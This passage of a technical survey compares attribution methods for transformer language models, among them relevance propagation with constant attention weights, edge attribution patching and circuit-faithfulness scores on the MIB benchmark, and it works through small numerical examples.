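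Integrated gradients did not solve the problem in the intact model either, with an AUC of 0.581. Gong and colleagues moved the head outputs from zero to their actual values in one attention layer at a time, so name movers in other layers were still available while a backup moved along its path. In the simplified model, moving both signals along the same path would give $q$ and $b$ 0.5 each, just as it divided the joint effect between the two keys earlier.

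#### Is the comparison fair?

The documented labels favour conditional methods because researchers originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of labels from the intact model alone, selecting heads that attend to the correct name and copy it but contribute little directly to the margin. Three of the five heads they found were already known as backups. On this set, conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

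A control experiment tested whether removing any three heads with a similar effect on the output would expose the same heads. It used the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the name movers in depth and in the size of their effect on the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than chance, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

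Single ablation performed poorly partly because it replaced each head's output with zero. Using the head's average output instead raised the AUC of single ablation from 0.603 to 0.753 and the AUC of conditional co-ablation from 0.941 to 0.974. The gap between the two methods narrowed from 0.34 to 0.22 but remained large.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked heads are all backups. Conditional co-ablation ranked only four of the eight documented backups in its top eight, and six in its top 20. Some of the other heads may also compensate, because the documented list may be incomplete. Dividing the second effect by the first, instead of subtracting the first from the second, put all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction partly because division is unstable when the first effect is close to zero.

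Before anything is removed, the backups can be partly identified by ranking heads by how strongly the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers, which gave an AUC of 0.93. This is consistent with the proof about dormant backups, because the proof covers scores that consider each component separately and this ranking compares heads with each other. But heads that are active together may have different functions. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with each method's top eight heads, and compared the resulting margins with those after removing the documented backups. The average difference was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.79 for the activity ranking and 1.24 for random heads. By this measure, conditional co-ablation's selection was only somewhat closer to the documented backups than a random one.

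#### Beyond the names task

No other model has documented backup labels, so the evidence from elsewhere is less direct. Gong and colleagues applied conditional co-ablation to four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, two involved in the names task and two in induction, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They compared the method's scores with how much the output worsened when they prevented each head from responding to the removal. The average rank correlation was 0.12 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.20), so the scores contain some information about which heads compensate but predict their ranking poorly.

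In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more selected by each method. They divided the drop in performance by the drop when the ten additional heads were chosen at random. This ratio, averaged over model families, was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation, 6.86 for GradDrop, 6.59 for attribution patching and 4.20 for single ablation, with both gradient methods applied to the intact model. The averages depend heavily on Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratio was about 22 for conditional co-ablation and both gradient methods. Conditional co-ablation beat GradDrop in five of the eight models and lost in three, so its large advantage on the names task did not carry over to this test.

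## Methods that treat attention weights as constants

Many of the problems with gradients through the queries and keys come from the softmax. Some methods avoid these problems by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, but the derivative ignores any change in the weights.

### What constant weights leave out

If the weights are constant, a head's output depends only on its values, and every query and key has a gradient of exactly zero.

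In the first example, the head has scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 4, 1 and 0. Gradient times input attributes 2.91 to the values, 0.99 to the query and 0.99 to the keys. These total about 4.9, but the output is 2.91. When the attention weights are treated as constants, the values still receive 2.91 and the query and keys receive nothing, so the attributions sum to the output.

Any earlier component that affects the output only by changing where this head attends also gets an attribution of zero. On the names task, some heads in GPT-2 small change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. An explanation that treats the name movers' attention weights as constants omits this effect.

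Constant weights also change what a value's score means. When an experimenter masks a token, the softmax redistributes its weight. Let $r_j$ be the average value at the other positions, weighted by the attention they receive. Masking position $j$ lowers the head's output by

$$a_j (v_j - r_j)$$

while constant weights give $a_j v_j$. The two agree when the other positions contribute nothing on average. In the three-position head with two interchangeable keys, constant weights give the first position 0.498, but masking it costs the head only 0.003. The larger number is what the position supplied on this run, and the smaller is what the head would lose without it.

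### Two sets of relevance rules

Constant weights are best known from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network as a quantity called relevance. At a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to an output of 10, they receive 60 and 40 per cent of its relevance. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Implementations add a small constant to the output before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero.

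*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to an attention head by holding its attention weights constant. This makes the head linear in its values, and all the relevance goes to them. The method, later called CP-LRP, also holds the divisor in layer normalization constant.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that stopping at the softmax leaves the problem of nonlinear operations unsolved. Their method sends relevance through the softmax as well. For a head with scalar values, output $o$ and incoming relevance $R_o$, it works as follows:

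1. Split the relevance of each product $a_j v_j$ equally between the weight and the value:

$$R_{a_j} = R_{v_j} = \frac{a_j v_j}{2o}\, R_o$$

2. Pass the weights' relevance back to the scores:

$$R_{s_j} = s_j \Big(R_{a_j} - a_j \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big)$$

3. Split each score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

The equal splits prevent the double counting of products described earlier. The softmax rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which has a constant term as well as input terms. In the example above, the values and the weights each receive 1.45 of the 2.91. The softmax rule passes only 0.49 of the weights' share to the scores, which gives the query and the keys 0.25 each. The remaining 0.96 goes to the constant term. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that such a term absorbs relevance, so conservation holds only if the constant term is counted as an input.

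Adding the same constant to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, but it also changes the relevance that the softmax rule assigns to the scores. Adding 10, for example, changes the relevance from 0.73, −0.23 and 0 to 4.37, −2.57 and −1.31. A bias in the key projection can cause such a shift, because it adds the same amount to every score at a position.

Propagating relevance through the softmax also fails to recover a query's effect when gradients miss it, because AttnLRP's rule uses the ordinary softmax derivative, which is small when the attended values are alike. In the head with two interchangeable keys, AttnLRP gives the query a relevance of 0.004, but setting the query to zero lowers the output by 0.330.

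*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method used relevance rules only in attention blocks, not in feedforward blocks. If AttnLRP outperforms one of those implementations, the difference may therefore have little to do with how the two methods treat attention.

#### Constant weights with credit for queries and keys

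A method can hold the weights constant and still give queries and keys some of the credit they would otherwise lose. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, divide the credit at each attended position equally among the query, the key and the value, then divide each third among the earlier components that built it. They tested this on 100 prompts from the names task by tracing back from the three name movers in GPT-2 small. The heads that suppress the repeated name appeared in every trace along the queries, with a median rank of 1, and in 48 per cent of traces along the keys, with a median rank of 10.

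But the one-third share is a convention. If every position had the same value, changing the query would not affect the output, but the query would still receive a third of the credit. Chen and colleagues also found that components in the first layer receive high credit whether or not the prompt contains the task, so they warn that this credit can differ from causal effect.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

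*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two sets of rules on two versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. One version was trained to classify the sentiment of short texts from the SST dataset, and the other was trained on the longer reviews in IMDB. For each text, the researchers masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They then correlated these changes with each method's attributions and averaged the correlations over the texts.

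| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP (constant weights) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the value vectors. Treating attention weights as constants in AttnLRP more than doubled its correlation with leave-one-out scores on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that this is because longer texts contain more correlated features. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each feature individually, so if a review makes the same point twice, each mention may score close to zero.

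To find out where constant weights helped, You et al. started from AttnLRP and switched to constant weights in only some layers. On SST, switching layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for all twelve layers. Switching layers 1 to 6 raised it only to 0.29, and the best single layer, the tenth, raised it to 0.32. They conclude that propagation through the softmax does the most harm in middle and late layers.

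The IMDB results support this for the middle layers but not for the last ones. The best correlation, 0.30, came from switching the first seven, eight or nine layers. Switching only layers 11 and 12 lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

You et al. attribute the harm mainly to the softmax rule, because a first-order expansion can't represent the large change caused by removing a token. However, switching to constant weights both blocks relevance at the softmax and gives the values all the relevance of each product instead of half. Under AttnLRP, a path through the values of six successive layers carries 1/64 of the relevance it would carry with constant weights, while a path along the residual stream loses nothing to this halving. Blocking relevance at the softmax while keeping the halving would separate the two causes.

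#### The order of multiplication

Another problem with the equal split is that the relevances depend on the order of multiplication, which You and colleagues demonstrate with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases.

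They then built two small image classifiers whose attention has no softmax, so the order of multiplication doesn't affect the output. The classifiers had identical weights and computed the same function using different orders of multiplication, but their AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for the two but agreed less with leave-one-out, with a correlation of −0.37, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two products, so the order of multiplication is fixed.

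### Relevance rules in attribution patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance rules to estimate the effects of activation patching. The method follows attribution patching but multiplies the activation difference by a coefficient from LRP instead of the gradient, which takes the same amount of compute. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list constant attention weights among the available rules but did not use that rule in their experiments. They froze the divisor in layer normalization, changed how relevance passes through activation functions, and halved the products in models whose feedforward blocks multiply two signals.

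The rule for activation functions similarly treats part of the function as constant. GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and the rule holds $\Phi(x)$ constant, as if it were an attention weight. At $x = -0.75$, the slope of GELU is about 0.001, so the gradient predicts almost no change from a patch that raises $x$ to 1. The true change is 1.01. The rule uses $\Phi(-0.75) = 0.23$ as the slope and predicts 0.40, which is closer but still too small.

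Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs from the names task. Each cell in the table gives the Pearson correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feedforward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
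| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The gains for attention outputs were mostly small, because attribution patching was already accurate for these outputs in most of the models. In Qwen2-7B, RelP's correlations were no higher than 0.62 for any component type.

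These results are good evidence for the rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used, but not for treating attention weights as constants. Like the earlier correlations for attribution patching, they do not show whether the method finds important queries and keys.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs also hold attention weights constant. Each node is a feature, a direction in the model's activations that often has a recognizable meaning. Each edge measures how much one feature influences another in a later layer. Holding the attention weights constant makes these influences linear, so they can be added up.

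In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) explain that the graph shows that information moved from one token to another, but not which heads moved it or why they attended to that token. They say this makes the graphs useless for many prompts, because the choice of where to attend is the main thing to explain.

Their remedy is to break up the attention score. Suppose that the residual vector at the attending position is a sum of features $u_m$ with strengths $\alpha_m$, and the one at the attended position is a sum of features $w_n$ with strengths $\beta_n$. Because the score is a product of a query and a key, it becomes a sum over pairs of features:

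$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_m \sum_n \alpha_m \beta_n\, (u_m W_Q) \cdot (w_n W_K)$$

Further terms cover biases and the part of each vector that the features do not reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge to decide which heads' scores to examine.

#### Is a banana yellow or red?

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced both answers back to features on the word "banana". These features differed somewhat between the prompts, but the differences didn't explain why one set led to a feature for plausible properties and the other to a feature for statements that don't fit.

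Different groups of heads carried the information in the yellow prompt and the red prompt. In the yellow-prompt heads, pairing "yellow" on the query side with "banana" on the key side raised the attention score, while pairing "red" with "banana" lowered it. In the red-prompt heads, these effects were reversed.

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, but only in the input to these heads' queries. The first group of heads attended less to "banana", the other group attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A backward pass with constant attention weights would assign no attribution to these queries.

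#### Scores and weights

The decomposition explains the score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues do not yet have an automatic way to find the pairs of features that keep a head from attending elsewhere. A large contribution to a score may also have little effect on the output. In the head with two interchangeable keys, each key accounts for a score of 5, but setting either one to zero changes the output by only 0.003. The decomposition reveals both keys, while patching either one alone would not, but measuring their effect on the output requires an intervention.

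Compensation between heads complicates those interventions. In a prompt where the model has to repeat an aunt's name, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the keys of roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to stop it from doing so. When they froze the attention weights of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect the Hydra effect, in which other heads compensate for the altered ones.

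### How much of an effect depends on attention weights

Freezing the attention weights in the forward pass directly measures what is lost by treating them as constants. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole residual vector at one position and layer with the vector from a second sentence. They then repeated the patch while keeping every later attention weight at its value from the unpatched run. With the weights frozen, the patches kept 0.90 of their summed effect across 18,221 combinations of task, position and layer in six small models.

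This is compatible with Kamath and colleagues' criticism. Suppose a head attends to the city name whether the prompt mentions Barcelona or Beijing. Patching one city in for the other changes the values but not the weights, so freezing the weights loses none of the effect. But a method with constant weights still can't explain why the head attended to the city rather than another word. In the banana example, changing the colour changes which heads attend to "banana", so freezing their weights would probably block much of the effect.

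The effect of freezing attention weights also depends on the type of intervention. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested a method that learns a single direction in the residual vector and patches only the part along it. Freezing the weights removed 39% of the summed effect of these patches, compared with 10% for patches of the whole vector. In one film review, patching the learned direction at a verb moved the model's answer by 86% of the change caused by replacing the entire input, but by only 9% with the weights frozen.

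For the learned directions, the loss also varied with the task. It was larger for words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence, than for subject-verb agreement. The 0.90 figure is a total over many tasks and locations, so losses could still be large at some of them. It also covers only attention after the patch. By the later layers, earlier heads have already moved much of the information between positions, and a patched vector contains the result. Attribution methods that hold the weights constant throughout the network also ignore how those earlier attention weights were computed.

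## Tests that run only the selected circuit

The experiments so far alter one component or a small group and leave the rest of the model intact. In a circuit test, the researcher instead ranks the model's connections by attribution score, keeps the highest-scoring fraction as the proposed circuit, and replaces everything else with activations from another prompt. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is enough to produce it. Because the test replaces thousands of connections at once, its result depends on joint effects that single patches can miss.

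### Running a circuit on its own

Most of these tests work with edges. An edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* runs the test as follows:

1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt. When assembling the input to a component, use the current output of each earlier component whose edge is in the circuit and the stored output of every other one.
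3. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer.

With $i_{uv} = 1$ if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, the input to $v$ is

$$h_v = \sum_u \big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \big)$$

Here $z'_u$ is the stored output of $u$ and $z_u$ is its output in the current run. $z_u$ may differ from $u$'s output in an undisturbed clean run, because $u$ may have received corrupted inputs.

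GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting the query, key and value inputs of each head separately. Of these, 20,880 (64 per cent) end in a query or a key. Circuit tests therefore cover the components that most of the recent comparisons with activation patching left out.

The usual measure of success is normalized faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

The margin $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the corrupted prompt. $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries corrupted activations. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit's margin equals the empty circuit's, and 1 means it equals the full model's.

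A circuit can reach a faithfulness score of 1 and still omit parts that matter. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, the circuit can leave out the other, such as a backup head, without lowering its score. The completeness test checks for such omissions by applying further random ablations to both the circuit and the full model and seeing whether they still behave alike. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* does not run this test because it takes a lot of compute and there is no obvious way to choose sensible ablations.

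### Scoring edges with gradients

Testing every edge by patching takes one forward pass per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these passes with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of corrupting an edge as

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_v}$$

The first factor depends only on the earlier component and the second only on the later one, so scoring every edge takes no more passes than ordinary attribution patching.

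Syed and colleagues tested EAP against circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for the names task, the greater-than task and Python docstring completion. On two of the three tasks, EAP separated the edges in the published circuit from the rest better than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect.

EAP did this without estimating patching effects accurately. On the docstring task, its scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues also concede that the circuits found by humans are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy measure of success.

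*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested whether EAP's circuits work when run alone, and compared them with circuits from EAP-IG, its version with integrated gradients. With five steps between the corrupted and clean input embeddings, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{k}{5}(e - e')}$$

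where $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was about 0.1 on the greater-than task for small circuits and at least 0.2 on naming the country of a capital city.

The largest gaps were on subject–verb agreement and on naming a thing's category. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first feedforward block, on which much of the later computation depends. Many of the heads it selected also had no incoming edge in the circuit, so they received only corrupted input and contributed nothing. The procedure removes such heads, which left EAP with an empty circuit at 100 and 200 edges.

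Exact patching did better than both gradient methods on the names task when each used the margin between the two names. Its circuits soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while the gradient circuits levelled off at 0.6. On the category task, however, an EAP-IG circuit reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, and neither exact-patching circuit did.

EAP-IG's scores correlated with the exact effects at above 0.8 on every task, higher than EAP's. But EAP's ranking of the full set of edges was closer to that of exact patching. EAP-IG's ranking was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges, which may be enough, since most of the other edges hardly matter to the circuit.

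Overlap with a known circuit, the measure Syed and colleagues used, doesn't guarantee that a circuit works. The circuits for the category and capital tasks have a component overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical sets. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit has only 0.20 on the category task.

### Two summary scores

Faithfulness depends on how many edges the circuit contains, and a method can do well at one size and badly at another. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and summarizes the curve in two ways:

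$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $C_k$'s faithfulness against $k$, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the full model's value of 1, and 0 is best.

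The invented curves below use fewer sizes.

| Proportion of edges | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.53 | 0.63 |

The benchmark joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so A's CPR is

$$0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.85 + 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1.00 = 0.91$$

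Method A's circuits behave almost exactly like the model. Method B's circuits favor the right answer up to twice as strongly as the model, which raises CPR and makes CMD much worse. CPR and CMD sum to 1 if the faithfulness curve never exceeds 1.

For CPR, *MIB* keeps the edges with the highest signed scores, which support the right answer. For CMD, it keeps those with the largest absolute scores, including edges that work against the right answer.

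Large circuits dominate both CPR and CMD. Of the benchmark's ten circuit sizes, the two largest, with 20 and 50 per cent of the edges, have a combined weight of 0.60, while those with 1 per cent or less have a combined weight of 0.014. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* aimed for circuits of 1 to 2 per cent because larger ones are harder to interpret, but success at that size hardly affects either score.

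The full model has a weight of 0.25, and its faithfulness is always 1. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0 until they contain every edge therefore scores 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD. Random circuits score close to these values.

### Results by model and task

The benchmark covers the names task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and ARC, a set of school science questions split into an easy and a challenge part. The table gives CPR and then CMD on the public test set. The GIM scores come from Edin and colleagues, and all scores use activations from a counterfactual prompt.

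| Task | Model | EAP | EAP-IG on inputs | GIM | Exact edge patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 1.20 / 0.03 | 1.85 / 0.03 | 2.24 / 0.02 | 2.30 / 0.02 |
| Names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 / 0.15 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 2.02 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 |
| Names | Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 / 0.06 | 3.20 / 0.04 | 3.54 / 0.05 | not run |
| Names | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 / 0.01 | 2.08 / 0.01 | 2.54 / 0.01 | not run |
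| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 1.09 / 0.00 | not run |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.85 / 0.07 | 1.16 / 0.08 | 2.47 / 0.10 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 1.49 / 0.08 | 1.64 / 0.06 | 2.52 / 0.03 | not run |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 / 0.09 | 1.05 / 0.14 | 1.65 / 0.21 | not run |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 1.08 / 0.04 | 1.53 / 0.04 | 2.36 / 0.04 | not run |
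| ARC, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.11 | 1.04 / 0.11 | 1.39 / 0.16 | not run |
| ARC, challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.82 / 0.18 | 0.98 / 0.22 | 1.65 / 0.17 | not run |
| Average | | 0.93 / 0.08 | 1.56 / 0.07 | 2.13 / 0.07 | |

On CPR, GIM beats the other two gradient methods in all eleven settings. On CMD, it beats EAP-IG in three settings, ties in four and loses in four. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, since the sign of an edge's score affects selection for CPR but not for CMD.

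GIM flattens the softmax, freezes layer normalization and halves the gradient at products, and the benchmark tests all three changes together. Edin and colleagues removed the changes one at a time only when scoring input tokens, so the CPR results do not show how much of the gain comes from correcting for attention self-repair.

Some of the results are too unstable to justify two decimal places. The multiple-choice test set has only 50 prompts. On the ARC challenge questions, *MIB* reports a CPR for EAP of 0.82 on the public test set and 0.26 on a private one, which is the level of a random circuit. EAP-IG's CPR falls from 0.98 to 0.31, but the CMD scores of both methods hardly change.

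The table also omits methods that score individual neurons. These methods did poorly on most tasks, partly because including a neuron also adds a share of all its outgoing edges to the circuit. But on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, integrated gradients on neurons had a CMD of 0.33 and a CPR of 1.87, higher than GIM's CPR of 1.65.

### How exact patching can produce a worse circuit

Exact edge patching measures the quantity that EAP approximates, yet EAP-IG scores higher than exact patching on CPR in both Qwen settings. This can happen because the benchmark tests sets of edges, while exact patching scores each edge alone.

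Suppose that edges A and B are interchangeable and edge C makes a small contribution of its own. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal to 1 for clean activations and 0 for corrupted ones, let the margin be

$$m = a + b - ab + 0.2c$$

The full model has a margin of 1.2. Edges A and B are interchangeable, so corrupting either one alone changes nothing. Corrupting C lowers the margin by 0.2, so exact patching ranks C first. A one-edge circuit containing C recovers 17 per cent of the margin, while one containing A would recover 83 per cent. Integrated gradients with all three edges moving together gives A and B 0.5 each and C 0.2, so its one-edge circuit would contain A or B.

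If the circuit can hold two edges, integrated gradients selects A and B and recovers only 83 per cent, whereas C with either one recovers 100 per cent. Exact patching could find that combination by luck, but in a real model A and B would be tied with thousands of irrelevant edges that also score zero. Neither ranking accounts for how an edge's value depends on which others are already in the circuit.

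Redundancy may not be the main reason for the Qwen results, though. In this example, the ordinary gradient also gives A and B a score of zero, so EAP should do no better than exact patching. But in Qwen-2.5, EAP has a CMD of 0.15 on the names task, compared with 0.49 for exact patching, and 0.07 on multiple choice, compared with 0.36. Gradients sometimes overrate redundant components, as they did for the two interchangeable keys earlier. A simpler explanation is sample size. *MIB* ran exact patching on fewer examples because it takes so long, which may have made its ranking less reliable. Running both methods on the same examples would separate the two explanations.

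Considering many edges at once doesn't guarantee a better circuit either. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep by randomly corrupting many of them together. On the names task, its CPR was 0.97 in GPT-2 and 0.98 in Qwen-2.5, well below EAP-IG's 1.85 and 1.63. However, it was trained to preserve the model's behaviour, not to exceed it, and it scored 0.03 in both models on CMD, which suits that objective better.

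### When a circuit outperforms the model

A CPR above 1 means that, on average across sizes, the circuits' outputs favor the right answer more strongly than the full model's output does. GIM's average CPR of 2.13 includes a fixed contribution of 0.25 from the full model, so the smaller circuits have a weighted average faithfulness of about 2.5. On the names task in Gemma-2, the corresponding value is 4.4.

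Such circuits leave out components that oppose the right answer. The names task has several, including the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small. Removing them raises the margin, but the model uses them to compute its answer. A high CPR is therefore good evidence that a method finds components that support the answer, but poor evidence that its circuit matches the model. Edin and colleagues describe GIM as more faithful than the other methods based on its CPR, but under the benchmark's definition, a circuit matches the model most closely when its faithfulness is 1.

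Selecting edges by absolute score does not always prevent this. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) selected features that way in Pythia-70M, and one of its circuits had a faithfulness of 3.48.

#### The objection to CMD

Edin and colleagues report CMD in an appendix and call it flawed. They argue that when a method correctly identifies a strongly negative edge, selecting edges by absolute score adds that edge to the circuit, which lowers faithfulness and worsens the method's CMD.

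A method that scores an edge wrongly can stay closer to a faithfulness of 1 than a correct method does. Suppose four edges have additive contributions, three of +1 and one of −2, for a total of 1, and edges are added in order of absolute score. A correct method adds the negative edge first, so the faithfulness of its successive circuits is −2, −1, 0 and 1. A method that wrongly scores the negative edge at zero adds it last and gets 1, 2, 3 and 1. The distances from 1 sum to 6 for the correct method and 3 for the wrong one.

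CMD can also favor the correct method. With contributions of +3, −2.5 and +0.5, adding edges in the correct order gives running totals of 3, 0.5 and 1, while missing the negative edge gives 3, 3.5 and 1. The distances from the full total of 1 sum to 2.5 for the correct method and 4.5 for the wrong one. CMD penalizes a correct method when a large negative edge enters the circuit before the many small positive edges that outweigh it, and favors the method when the negative edge offsets a large positive one.

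The problem therefore comes from adding edges strictly by absolute size. CMD still measures whether the circuit behaves like the model, which CPR doesn't. Researchers disagree about which score to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, tested RelP's relevance rules on the benchmark and reported only CMD.

### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight circuit methods in a BlackboxNLP workshop competition that used the same benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

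Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how edges are chosen for the circuit. They recalculated the scores on resampled training data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the strongest positive edges and the rest by absolute score, which limits how many negative edges can enter early. They also chose the edges by solving an optimization problem instead of adding them greedily. Together, these changes gave a CMD of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, the CMD was 0.45, much worse than ordinary EAP-IG's 0.14.

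Mondorf and colleagues' best entry, which *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) calls hybrid-ens, averages the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to prune. Its CPR was 2.43 on the names task in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5, it was 1.88 on the names task and 1.19 on multiple choice. Exact edge patching scores 2.39 on the private test set for the names task in GPT-2, about the same as the ensemble.

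Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output, which prevents a path from getting credit for edges it shares with others. Their method's CPR was 2.24 on the names task in GPT-2 but only 0.35 in Qwen-2.5.

These scores are not strictly comparable with the baselines. Arad and colleagues say that their results come from the private test set, but the baseline scores in their tables match *MIB*'s scores for the public one. Edin and colleagues list hybrid-ens at 2.23, 1.88 and 1.22 in the three settings, and GIM at 2.24, 2.02 and 2.47. The only large difference is on multiple choice, where the test set has 50 prompts.

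### Models with a known circuit

Faithfulness scores cannot show whether a method found the right edges, because several circuits may preserve the same behaviour. Some researchers therefore build models whose circuit they know in advance. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates a program written in a small language directly into transformer weights. InterpBench instead trains transformers to carry out a specified circuit, so their weights are more like those of an ordinary model.

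*MIB* follows the InterpBench approach with a six-layer model that has four heads per layer and solves the names task. It measures how well each method separates true circuit edges from the others, using the area under the ROC curve.

| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, with averages as replacements | 0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
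| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

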